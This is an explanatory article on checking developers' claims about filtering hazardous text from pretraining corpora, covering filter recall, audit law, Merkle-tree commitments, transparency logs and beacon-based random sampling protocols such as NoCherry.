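# Merkle commitments to pretraining corpora and random spot-check audits

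## Filtered pretraining data and the need to check it

A spot-check audit of pretraining data tests a company's claim that it removed dangerous text from the data it used to train a language model. The company, called the developer, first publishes a hash of the filtered collection. A hash is a short string of characters that depends on every document, so any later change to the collection can be detected. An outside auditor then demands randomly chosen documents from the collection and reads them for dangerous content that the developer's filter missed.

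Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Over hundreds of billions of these predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and many skills. If the text explains how to culture a pathogen, the model may learn some of that too.

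A pretraining corpus is made up of documents, such as web pages, journal articles and forum threads. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained models on 409,935,485 documents from a public English-language web corpus. The documents held about 500 billion tokens, or some 1,200 each. A shorter second phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest mostly from academic text and question-and-answer material. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not meant to compete with the best models of their size.

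### Why developers remove text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of research on AI risks, reports that certain kinds of training text contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities. It describes filtering as an effective measure against some of these capabilities, but one made difficult by cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality, the many languages of the internet, and the fact that the same passage can be harmful in one context and harmless in another.

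A developer could instead leave the text in and train the finished model to refuse or forget. That approach is weakest for open-weight models, because an attacker can download the parameters and fine-tune them, meaning train them a little further on chosen text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, and that filtering the corpus resists it better. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of such hostile fine-tuning.

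### One filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues needed a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that they could study openly. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that borders on bioweapons work, and 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. Their two-stage filter looks for documents that resemble those papers.

The first stage is a keyword list. The researchers prompted a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers, then prompted it again to confirm that each term on its own pointed to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses" but also "bioinformatics", which suggests that it catches a lot of harmless text. The 91.58% of pretraining documents with too few of these terms go straight into the training data. The paper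 gives the cut-off as "two or more" terms in one place and "more than two" in another, a small discrepancy that an auditor would have to settle before rerunning the filter.

The second stage is a classifier that can review whatever the keyword list flags. The researchers made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits each long document into chunks, estimates the probability that each chunk holds unwanted content, and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold, which was usually very low, at 0.0105. Even with the classifier running on both phases, filtering used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training.

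Because the classifier is optional and its threshold adjustable, the same design yields very different filters:

| Variant | Method | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Keyword list alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | Keyword list alone in pretraining, list and classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak | List and classifier in both phases, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

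On the pretraining corpus, the strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents and the extra-weak filter about 3.9 million, though both had the same raw text and the same target. A developer who announces that it removed 8% of its data has therefore disclosed how aggressively it cut, but very little about what it missed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, describes a keyword filter with a quite different target that flagged a similar share of pretraining data, 9.30%. Its designers deliberately accepted many false alarms and thought the method was probably unsuitable for production use.

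Removal is also rarely the last step. In the annealing phase of the weak variant, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the proportion of science similar. *Alignment Pretraining* drew its replacements at random from the remaining text. Some documents therefore occur more than once in its training data, and an auditor has to know whether the developer's declaration counts the repeats.

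### Recall, precision, prevalence and residual rate

All documents that a developer collects before hazard filtering make up the raw corpus. The filter splits it into the retained corpus, which the developer declares as training data, and the discarded set. A hazardous document is one that meets the declared hazard criteria when judged correctly, whatever the filter made of it. Four rates describe the result:

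- Recall is the share of hazardous documents in the raw corpus that the filter removed.
- Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous.
- Prevalence is the share of the raw corpus that is hazardous.
- The residual rate is the share of the retained corpus that is hazardous.

If a fraction p of the N documents in a raw corpus contain the content to be filtered out, and a filter with recall r removes R documents in total, then the fraction of remaining documents that still contain that content is (1 − r) × p × N ÷ (N − R).

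On a labelled test set, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues reached a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% when the test documents came only from the WMDP collections and 44% when the researchers added web documents that Llama had labelled. The recall is high, but more than a third of the test set consisted of proxy documents, most of them scientific papers or machine-written reworkings of papers as lectures, exams and articles. The researchers made the reworkings because they worried that a classifier trained on papers alone would do badly on the variety of the web. A test of this kind cannot show how many hazardous pages got through the filter among the 410 million real documents.

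A hypothetical developer collects 500 million raw documents, of which 500,000 (0.1%) are hazardous. Its filter removes 40 million documents and keeps 460 million. At 99% recall, the filter catches 495,000 of the hazardous documents and misses 5,000, for a residual rate of one in 92,000 retained documents. Precision is about 1.2%, so nearly 99 of every 100 removed documents are harmless. The corpus size and the share removed are close to those in *Deep Ignorance*, while the prevalence and recall are assumptions.

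If recall drops to 90%, the filter misses 50,000 hazardous documents, ten times as many, and one retained document in 9,200 is hazardous. The developer's public statement can stay the same if the filter still removes 40 million documents.

Calculating a filter's recall requires an estimate of how many hazardous documents the raw corpus held, as well as the number the filter missed. Five thousand misses mean 99% recall if the raw corpus held 500,000 hazardous documents, but only 90% if it held 50,000.

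### Why a statement about filtering is hard to check

Developers tend to publish only brief accounts of how they filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has one paragraph on safety filtering. It lists sexual content and personal information among the targets, leaves harm-specific detection to future work, and gives neither the share of data removed nor an error rate. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they measured success.

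Longer statements would help, but an outsider would still have nothing to compare them with. Developers guard their corpora as trade secrets, and the text may include copyrighted and personal material. The discarded set is even more sensitive, since it contains the most hazardous documents the developer could find. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed data out of caution. Because they started from a public corpus, an outsider with enough computing power could still repeat the filtering, which is impossible when the raw corpus is private. Even an outsider with full access could not read the whole corpus. Reading 460 million documents at one a minute, day and night, would take about 875 years.

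The finished model's answers are poor evidence about the filter. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a filter only selects documents, and that a model can still learn about the target subject from the remaining text, even after sophisticated selection. A model may therefore have some hazardous knowledge even if the filter worked as declared. A lack of that knowledge is also weak evidence of filtering, because a developer can suppress it later. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with unfiltered models in which hazardous knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining, and the two performed about equally well on tests that only put questions to the model.

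None of this presumes bad faith. A sincere developer may have a bug in its pipeline, or may add a new source of text after the filter has run. An audit that can catch both the sincere error and the false claim needs four things:

1. A fixed population. The auditor must know that the collection under examination is the one the developer declared, with no document swapped or deleted since. A Merkle tree, which condenses all the documents into a single published hash, can provide this.
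2. A fair draw. If the developer picks the documents, or can predict the auditor's picks, it can make sure that those are clean. Chance has to choose, and neither party may be able to steer it.
3. A correct judgement. Someone has to decide whether each drawn document is hazardous, and when hazards are this rare, small errors swamp the result. In the example above, an auditor who wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would raise about 92 false alarms for every hazardous document found.
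4. A link to training. A developer could commit to a spotless corpus, pass every check on it, and train the model on other text that it never declared.

### What the law gives an auditor

Illinois and the European Union have the most relevant rules, but neither expressly entitles an independent auditor to draw documents from the pretraining corpus of a general-purpose model. Illinois comes closest in the United States with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. That month, the law firm DLA Piper described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) as the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits. California and New York have similar transparency laws without that requirement. A draft federal bill would create licensed audit organisations, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

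From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are the developer's own written protocols for managing catastrophic risks such as expert-level help with biological weapons. The auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, but the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

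These access provisions don't mention training data, so an auditor's access to it depends on the developer's framework. If the framework lists pretraining filters among its safeguards, an auditor has a fair argument that checking them requires documents from the corpus. If it relies on other safeguards, the argument is much weaker. The audit report must describe its methods and the kind of information reviewed, so the published version, which the developer may redact, could show whether the auditor looked at any training text. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. According to DLA Piper, penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A false claim about filtering might fall under that ban, but enforcing it would require someone to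 discover that the claim was false.

The European Union's AI Act contains a right to inspect training data, but for a different class of product: it applies to the certification of high-risk AI systems. Under *Annex VII* in the European Commission's online edition, a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) can get full access to training, validation and testing data sets where its task requires it, remotely if necessary.

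General-purpose models, which include large language models, fall under other provisions. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, empowers the Commission to evaluate these models, to appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access, including to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists what this access may include: model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and potentially every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Training data is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and employee-level access might be read to cover it. Article 91, which Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, is broader and allows the Commission to request any additional information it needs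 to assess compliance. A sample of training documents could arguably count as such information, though only the Commission could request it.

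## Committing to a corpus with a Merkle tree

An audit first needs a fixed set of documents, whatever right the auditor has to demand them. The developer can fix the set by publishing a commitment, a value that binds the developer to the data without revealing it.

### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a whole library. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives an output that looks unrelated.

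An audit relies on the collision resistance of SHA-256, which means that nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are far more possible documents than 32-byte strings, but a blind search for one would take around 2^128 attempts. A related property, second-preimage resistance, means that nobody can take a particular document and find a different one with the same hash. Recovering an unknown input from its hash is also infeasible, unless the input is easy to guess.

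A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single document against one published hash. If the developer instead hashed the whole corpus as one long file, that hash would also fix the contents, but checking one document would mean hashing all the others too, about 1.8 terabytes of text if 460 million documents average 4 kB each.

### A tree over four documents

Suppose the corpus holds four documents. For each one, the developer writes a record (R0 to R3) that contains the text and a few details about it, and draws a random 32-byte string called a salt (S0 to S3). Below, H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The bytes 00 and 01 label the two kinds of hash in the tree.

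1. The developer hashes each record with its salt to make a leaf: L0 = H(00 ‖ S0 ‖ R0), and likewise L1, L2 and L3.
2. It hashes the leaves in pairs: A = H(01 ‖ L0 ‖ L1) and B = H(01 ‖ L2 ‖ L3).
3. It hashes the two results together: root = H(01 ‖ A ‖ B).

```
          root
        /      \
       A        B
      / \      / \
    L0   L1  L2   L3
```

The developer publishes the root and keeps everything else private. If the auditor later demands the third document, the developer hands over an opening, which consists of the record R2, the salt S2 and an inclusion proof, here the hashes L3 and A. The auditor computes L2 from the record and the salt, combines it with L3 to get B, and combines A with B to get a root. If this root equals the published one, the record was in the tree when the developer published it.

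If the developer changes one character of R2 after publishing the root, L2 changes, and so do B and the root. The altered record could pass only if the developer found another input with the same hash somewhere along the path. This property is called binding.

A commitment should also be hiding, meaning the published value gives outsiders no information about the data. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol for spot checks on private datasets that uses salted hashes to hide the data. In the paper's analysis, binding needs only a collision-resistant hash function, whereas hiding also requires salts that are unpredictable and stay secret.

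### Why the leaves need salts

Without salts, each leaf would be just the hash of a document's text, and an outsider could test guesses about the corpus. The proof for the third document contains L3, the leaf of its neighbour. Anyone who sees the proof could hash a candidate text, such as a newspaper article or a leaked medical file, and compare the result with L3. A match would confirm that the corpus contains that text.

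The root alone is much safer, since a guesser would need the entire corpus to reproduce it. But every opening exposes the hash of one neighbouring leaf, and an audit may involve thousands of openings. If each leaf includes a random 32-byte salt, the guesser would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible.

Storing 460 million independent salts would take only about 15 GB, and Karamuk and colleagues' software avoids even this by deriving every salt from one secret. The developer then has to guard that secret closely, since anyone who obtained it could test guesses against every exposed leaf.

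Some designs leave salts out. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026) proposes a way to price training data and keep tamper-evident records of it. Its commitment to a model's parameters includes a random value, but the leaves of its dataset tree are unsalted hashes of the documents. The tree still binds the seller to the data, but it doesn't protect the contents from someone with a good list of candidate documents.

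### Why leaves and inner nodes need different prefixes

The bytes 00 and 01 stop anyone from passing off part of the tree as a document. Without them, A would be H(L0 ‖ L1). The developer could then present the 64-byte string L0 ‖ L1 as a document, with B as its whole proof, and the auditor would compute the true root. The same root would match both a corpus of four real documents and a corpus of two fake ones. A person reading a fake document would see only random-looking bytes, but an automated check might accept it.

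With the prefixes in place, the auditor puts 00 in front of anything the developer presents as a document before hashing it. The developer computed A with 01 in front, so the two hashes differ and the check fails.

The convention comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) specified the two prefixes in *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962), citing second-preimage resistance as the reason. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling kept them in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), and the log software documented on pkg.go.dev (2025) still defines both bytes as constants. The tree of Xu and colleagues has neither prefix.

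### The cost at 460 million documents

The hypothetical developer in the previous section keeps 460 million documents. This is a realistic size because O'Brien and colleagues had about 456 million documents left across their two training phases after applying the strong filter.

Each level of a Merkle tree halves the number of hashes. Since 460 million leaves is between 2^28 (about 268 million) and 2^29 (about 537 million), the tree has 29 levels of hashing between the leaves and the root. An inclusion proof contains one 32-byte hash for each level, so it is at most 29 × 32 = 928 bytes. An auditor who demands 10,000 documents receives about 9 MB of proofs along with some 40 MB of text.

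Building the tree also takes little compute. Karamuk and colleagues measured a hashing speed of 400 MiB per second on a laptop. At that speed, hashing 460 million documents of 4 kB would take about 73 minutes. Their software salted and listed 100,000 hashes in 0.2 seconds, which scales to about 15 minutes for this corpus, and the tree's inner nodes would need about as many short hashes again. The total comes to under two hours on one laptop, if its disk can read the text fast enough. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs to run their filter.

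In NoCherry, the data holder publishes the complete list of salted hashes rather than a Merkle root. Each item takes about 67 bytes, roughly the length of a 32-byte hash in hexadecimal. For 460 million documents the list would be about 31 GB, compared with 32 bytes for a root. Anyone can count the entries in a flat list, and an opening needs no inclusion proof because the hash is already public. But everyone who wants to verify the audit needs the whole list. Karamuk and colleagues identify the size of the commitment as the bottleneck for large datasets and name a Merkle version as future work.

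### What a leaf should record

A tree of bare texts would let the auditor read what the developer kept, but not check how the developer came to keep it. A more useful record has five fields:

| Field | What it holds | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical text | The exact bytes that the developer declares as training text, in a fixed encoding | Read the same text that the model is supposed to receive |
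| Source | Web address and collection date, or dataset name and item number | Compare the document with the original |
| Filter version | A hash of the keyword list, the classifier and the thresholds | Confirm which filter the developer declared, and rerun it |
| Filter score | Number of listed terms found and the classifier's highest probability, if it ran | Check that rerunning the filter gives the same result |
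| Number of uses | How often training will use the document | Work out how much of the training the document accounts for |

The text has to be canonical because even a trivial difference changes the hash. If the developer hashes a page with one kind of line break and the auditor's software converts it to another, an honest opening fails. The developer should also hash the text after all cleaning. Otherwise the auditor may read a tidy original while the model trains on different text.

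Scores raise a similar problem, because two machines can produce slightly different decimals from the same classifier. Xu and colleagues round model parameters to eight decimal places before hashing them, and a developer could do the same with filter scores. NoCherry's specification goes further and fixes the encoding of every byte, and Karamuk and colleagues report that a separately written implementation reproduced the same results.

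Recording the filter version and score lets an auditor check an opened document with little compute by rerunning the declared filter and comparing the result with the record. A mismatch suggests that the developer used another filter, or none, on that document. In the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, most documents never reach the classifier, so the record must distinguish "not scored" from a score of zero.

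The number of uses records how often a document was repeated. Documents can repeat because they replace removed text or because training runs for more than one pass over the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass, so some documents were used again. A developer could enter a repeated document as several leaves or as a single leaf with a count. With one leaf per use, a document used ten times is ten times as likely to be drawn in a random audit as a document used once.

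Existing designs already include parts of this record:

- Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, use commitments that cover data sources, licences, preprocessing and quotas on how much of each kind of data a training run may use.
- Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, studies attacks that corrupt the labels of a sound-recognition dataset. Each leaf of the proposed tree covers a sample's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, and the training program stops if the root doesn't match.
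- *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carries out, puts each item's position in its leaf, so nobody can present the item as if it stood elsewhere in the list.

The record could also contain a hash of the text instead of the text itself. The developer could then open the source and filter score of many documents without revealing what they say, and hand over the text only for some. The inner hash would need its own salt, because otherwise anyone who saw the opened record could test guesses about the text in the way described above.

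The tree fixes the contents of each leaf without verifying them, so a developer can still enter a false source or an invented score. The commitment helps the auditor because the developer can't revise an entry after learning which documents the auditor wants.

### The document count

A Merkle root has the same length whether it commits to four documents or 460 million, so the developer has to publish the number of documents along with the root. If the developer could declare the number later, it could put its worst documents at the end of the list and declare a total that excludes them, so the auditor would never draw one.

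When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one, so a corpus of three documents has the same root as a corpus of those three with the last one repeated. Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency avoids this by splitting the list of leaves at the largest power of two below its length. Seven documents, for example, become a group of four and a group of three. No hash is duplicated, and the number of leaves determines the exact shape of the tree.

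If a developer declared a false document count, some of the openings would fail. In the seven-leaf example from Laurie and colleagues, the proof for the fifth document contains three hashes, but in a six-document tree it would contain two. A developer that declared six documents for the seven-document tree could not open the fifth, because the auditor's software would look for a leaf where the tree has an inner node.

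This check works only if the auditor requests an affected position. A developer could hide a large group of documents beneath a single position, and a modest sample would probably miss it. The developer would gain little, though, because it could instead leave the documents out of the tree and train on them anyway.

### Committing to the discarded set

The developer should build a second tree over the documents that the filter removed, and publish its root and count together with those of the retained corpus. Any estimate of the filter's recall depends on both sets. Without this commitment, the developer could later pad the removed set with hazardous documents it never collected, which would make the filter look better than it was.

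Publishing the two roots together also fixes the size of the raw corpus, which is the sum of the two counts. A developer could not later move an embarrassing document from the retained corpus to the discarded set without changing both roots.

In the running example, the discarded set has 40 million documents. Its tree would have 26 levels, an inclusion proof would be at most 832 bytes, and hashing the text would take about six minutes at the laptop speed above. Storing the documents securely is a bigger burden. The commitment is useless for the audit if the developer has deleted the documents, so the developer has to keep a concentrated collection of hazardous text until the audit is over.

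Salts matter most for the discarded set. If its hashes were published unsalted, anyone could hash the pages of a public web crawl, keep those that matched, and recover much of the hazardous material the developer had removed.

A developer may have to delete some committed documents before the audit, for example under a court order. It can erase a document's text and salt but keep the leaf hash, which the proofs for neighbouring documents still need. After that, it can no longer open that position. Karamuk and colleagues recommend that auditors count a selected item without an opening as a failure, but applied strictly, that rule would penalise lawful deletions too. A sensible protocol would require the developer to log each deletion and its reason before the audit sample is drawn.

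### Proving that a document is absent

An inclusion proof shows that a document is in the corpus. An auditor sometimes wants proof that a document is absent, such as a particular paper on enhancing a virus. The tree described so far can't provide this, because the paper could be at any of the 460 million positions that the auditor hasn't seen, but two variants of the tree can.

In a sorted tree, the developer arranges the leaves in order of their documents' hashes. To show that a paper is absent, the developer opens two neighbouring leaves, one with a document hash just below the paper's hash and one just above. Since the leaves are in order and no leaf lies between these two, the paper isn't in the tree. This takes two inclusion proofs, which total at most 1,856 bytes in the example. The proof fails if the developer put leaves out of order, so the auditor also has to test that randomly chosen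 neighbours are correctly sorted.

A sparse Merkle tree has a position for every possible hash, 2^256 in all, and nearly every position is empty. To prove absence, the developer shows that the paper's position holds the agreed value for "empty". The software doesn't have to build the whole tree, because all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, which it can compute once. For the same reason, a proof needs only about 30 hashes specific to this corpus, even though the tree has 256 levels.

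Both variants make hiding harder. The auditor must be able to work out where the paper would be, so its position can't depend on a secret salt. A developer could use a verifiable random function (a keyed hash with a proof that it was calculated correctly), but this adds complexity.

A more serious weakness is that an absence proof covers only one exact string of bytes. If the developer adds a space to the paper, the altered version gets an unrelated hash and a different position. The proof that the original is absent remains valid, but the model can still learn everything in the paper. This can happen without any trickery, since web copies of the same text routinely differ in headers, hyphenation or page numbers.

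Hashing smaller pieces helps only a little. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for making training runs verifiable, combines a secure hash with a rolling hash, which software can update with little computation as it moves along a text. A verifier can then check any fragment of the training data. A developer could use fragments to detect lightly edited copies, but not paraphrases or translations. Absence proofs are therefore best suited to questions about exact files, such as whether the corpus contains the published copy of a test set. They can't establish that a corpus is free of hazardous knowledge, so the audit needs people or classifiers to judge what documents mean.

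### Dating the root

A commitment proves little if the developer can replace it after the auditor has chosen documents. Sending the root to the auditor beforehand would satisfy the auditor, but outsiders would have to trust that the two had not later agreed on a new root. Publishing the root in a transparency log gives outsiders evidence of when the developer committed to it. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but not alter unnoticed.

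In Certificate Transparency, for example, the log is itself a Merkle tree with each entry as a leaf. When someone submits an entry, the log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to including the entry within a set time. At regular intervals, the log also produces a signed tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the log's current root. For a corpus, the entry would contain the corpus root, the discarded set's root and the two document counts. Anyone can use an inclusion proof to confirm that a log with a given tree head contains the entry.

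A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that entries have only been added to the end of the log. If a log had three entries in May and seven in June, four hashes are enough to confirm that the first three are unchanged. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the log's size. An operator therefore can't insert a new corpus root among the old entries without contradicting a tree head that others have already saved.

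The date shows only that the root existed by then, not when the developer assembled the corpus or ran the filter. This is enough for the draw, because the root only has to be older than the random numbers that pick the documents.

The two specifications differ on how far to trust the log. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues called the logs "untrusted" because anyone could compare roots and expose a log that showed different things to different people. Version 2.0 warns that a misbehaving log can still show people different things, and that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until better safeguards exist. Comparing roots works only if people do it, so for a corpus audit, the auditor, a regulator and a few independent organisations could each save the log's tree heads and check that theirs agree.

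In NoCherry, the data holder instead registers its commitment with several independent servers, each of which signs a timestamped receipt. The auditor decides in advance which servers' receipts it will require, and all of those servers would have to collude with the developer to backdate the commitment. The protocol has no public log, but Karamuk and colleagues list adding one as a possible improvement.

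Existing certificate logs cannot record corpus roots as they stand, because they accept only certificates from recognised authorities, but Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. Dahme suggests recording dataset roots in an append-only log or on a blockchain, and *OVIG* places the roots of the starting model and the dataset on a blockchain before training begins.

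### Published hashes of real corpora

These designs have had little use at scale. Dahme worked with about 9,600 audio clips, Karamuk and colleagues timed their software on 100,000 items, and the version of NoCherry that they timed had not been used in production. No developer is widely known to have published a Merkle root or a list of hashes for a private pretraining corpus, although one could have done so without attracting much notice.

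Public corpora come closest to such a commitment. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered training mix on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. EleutherAI's *filtering-pretraining-mix*, on the same site, has a public commit identifier. Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git, a version-control system in which a commit identifier is a hash that depends on the stored files, so anyone who recorded the full identifier could later detect a change to the dataset.

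Such an identifier covers files that may each hold many documents, so it gives no compact proof for a single document. It has no salts, which is harmless when the data are public. It also does not record which filter ran or what the filter removed. A developer with a private corpus would have to add all three features, but the estimates above suggest that computing power would not be the obstacle.

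## Drawing documents at random after the commitment

The developer must commit to the corpus by publishing its roots and document counts before a random draw selects the documents the auditor will read. The developer opens those documents only after the draw.

Drawing the sample before the commitment would ruin the audit. In the running example, the developer keeps 460 million documents, and the auditor might read 10,000 of them. A developer that knew the 10,000 positions in advance could read those documents, replace any hazardous ones and then build the tree. Every inclusion proof would be valid, but the auditor would learn nothing about the other 459,990,000 documents.

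### Why neither party should pick the sample

Even if the developer picks the sample with a fair random number generator, nobody else can tell whether it ran the generator once or reran it until the selection looked good.

If the auditor picks the documents instead, outsiders have to trust the auditor. Under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor, and a friendly auditor could share its picks early or avoid parts of the corpus with known problems. An honest auditor can't prove that it did neither. Karamuk and colleagues point out this gap in TRUCE, a system for testing models on private benchmarks, in which the auditor samples items with its own random numbers and third parties cannot recheck the selection. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the same problem. Its goals include preventing auditors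 from biasing selections "or being accused of it", and keeping the audited party from knowing the selections in advance.

The two parties could also generate a random number together by each committing to a secret number, then revealing both numbers and adding them. But whoever reveals last knows the total before the other party does and can back out if it is unfavorable to them. Outsiders also couldn't rule out that the two had agreed on the numbers beforehand. A public source of randomness that neither party controls avoids both problems.

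An auditor may also examine particular documents, such as everything from a suspicious website, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random draw's. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the US regulator of company auditors, likewise says that items the auditor has decided to examine in full are not part of the sampled items.

### Earlier public draws

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has long had a similar problem. Each year it draws ten members of a nominating committee from a pool of volunteers, which numbered around 100 in 2004. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, describes the method. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers, an exact algorithm, and the names of future public lotteries whose results the algorithm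 will use. After the lotteries, anyone can hash the winning numbers, divide the result by the number of volunteers and use the remainder to find the first pick. A second hash, divided by the number of volunteers left, gives the next pick in the same way.

Eastlake advises against using stock prices, which proved to be poor random sources because of trading suspensions, mergers and changes in rounding. He also recommends that the last source to report supply a large part of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over that source could calculate which result would produce the selection they wanted.

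Election officials use public draws too. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result, and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong or they have counted every ballot by hand. The draw relies on a ballot manifest, a list of the containers and the number of ballots in each, which serves the same purpose as the published document count. NIST started its beacon project partly because the cryptographer Ronald Rivest suggested that public randomness could help with auditing voting machines.

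### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes unpredictable random values on a schedule. NIST's design publishes 512 bits at regular intervals, for example once a minute, with a timestamp and a signature. If only one organisation runs a beacon, users have to trust it not to look at the values early or pass them on.

NoCherry, the protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, uses a beacon called drand, which spreads this trust over a group called the League of Entropy. Each computer in the network, or node, holds a share of a secret signing key. In each round, the nodes sign the round number with their shares, and any group above a set threshold can combine its partial signatures into one full signature. The hash of that signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the nodes can't produce several and choose among them.

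NoCherry uses the quicknet version, which emits a value every three seconds. Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, put the threshold at 12 of 22 nodes. Twelve colluding nodes could reconstruct the key and calculate every future value. A developer with these values could privately change a salt and recompute the draw until the sample missed every hazardous document. According to the drand website, the league has 15 independent organisations, fewer than the nodes Romailler counted. Some members may have left, or some may run several nodes, in which case fewer than 12 organisations would need to collude.

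One beacon value contains far less randomness than a large sample needs. By Eastlake's formula, choosing ten people from 100 completely at random takes 44 bits, while choosing 10,000 documents from 460 million takes about 169,000. A drand value has 256. The software therefore stretches the value with HMAC, a keyed hash function whose outputs nobody can distinguish from random ones without the key. Most of the possible samples can never come up, but the developer can't exploit this because it must fix its corpus before the value exists.

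### NoCherry step by step

In a corpus audit, the developer would follow the protocol of Karamuk and colleagues like this:

1. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the result again with a secret random salt. This gives a list with one salted hash per document.
2. It adds the document count, the share of documents to draw, a name for the audit and the number of the current beacon round, called the anchor round. It signs the whole package, and the hash of the signed content identifies this commitment from then on.
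3. It sends the commitment to several independent servers at once. Each server records the arrival time and refuses the commitment unless the beacon value two rounds after the anchor is still more than a second away.
4. When that value appears, each server combines it with the commitment's hash to get a seed, and the seed determines which documents the developer has to open.
5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected documents.
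6. The developer hands over the selected documents with their salts.
7. The auditor, or anyone else with the receipts and documents, checks the signatures and hashes and repeats the selection. This needs no contact with the servers, so the evidence remains checkable if they shut down.

The paper offers two ways to select documents. In per-item mode, each document has a small, independent chance of selection, so the sample size varies. Batch mode draws an exact number. The seed generates a series of 64-bit numbers. The first picks one of the 460 million positions, the second picks one of the remaining 459,999,999, and so on. The developer sets the rate in whole parts per million, and a rate of 22 would select 10,120 documents.

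The anchor round keeps a small network delay from putting two servers in different rounds, which could happen if each server used the next beacon value after the commitment arrived. Karamuk and colleagues tested this by spreading the arrivals at three servers over up to three seconds. Without an anchor, the servers split across two rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those the two rounds selected different documents. A developer could then show only the receipt with the more favorable sample. With the anchor, the servers accepted 807 submissions and never disagreed.

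### What the protocol assumes

The protocol assumes that its hash functions and signatures are secure, that HMAC outputs behave like random numbers, and that the number of colluding beacon nodes stays below a threshold. It also assumes that at least one of the servers whose receipts the auditor requires reports arrival times truthfully, from a clock accurate to within a second.

The last assumption is the weakest, because a server that colludes with the developer can accept a commitment after the draw and sign an earlier time, and nothing in its receipt would reveal this. The anchor doesn't help, because the beacon's schedule is public and anyone can write an old round number into a new commitment. The auditor therefore requires receipts from several servers. Karamuk and colleagues sketch their security arguments and don't claim to have proved them.

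The evidence so far is also modest. The three servers ran on a local testbed with the live beacon, so the tests didn't measure delays across the internet. Each commitment covered only 20 items. Nobody has reported a test on a pretraining corpus. The authors plan to use the protocol first for a video-model benchmark in which independent institutions hold private test cases.

The current design would be hard to use with a pretraining corpus, because every server would have to receive the flat list of hashes, about 31 GB for 460 million documents, within five seconds of signing. Each server would need a connection of about 50 gigabits per second. Replacing the list with a Merkle root would shrink the commitment to a few hundred bytes. Batch mode suits a root well, because the auditor can work out the selected positions from just the seed and the document count.

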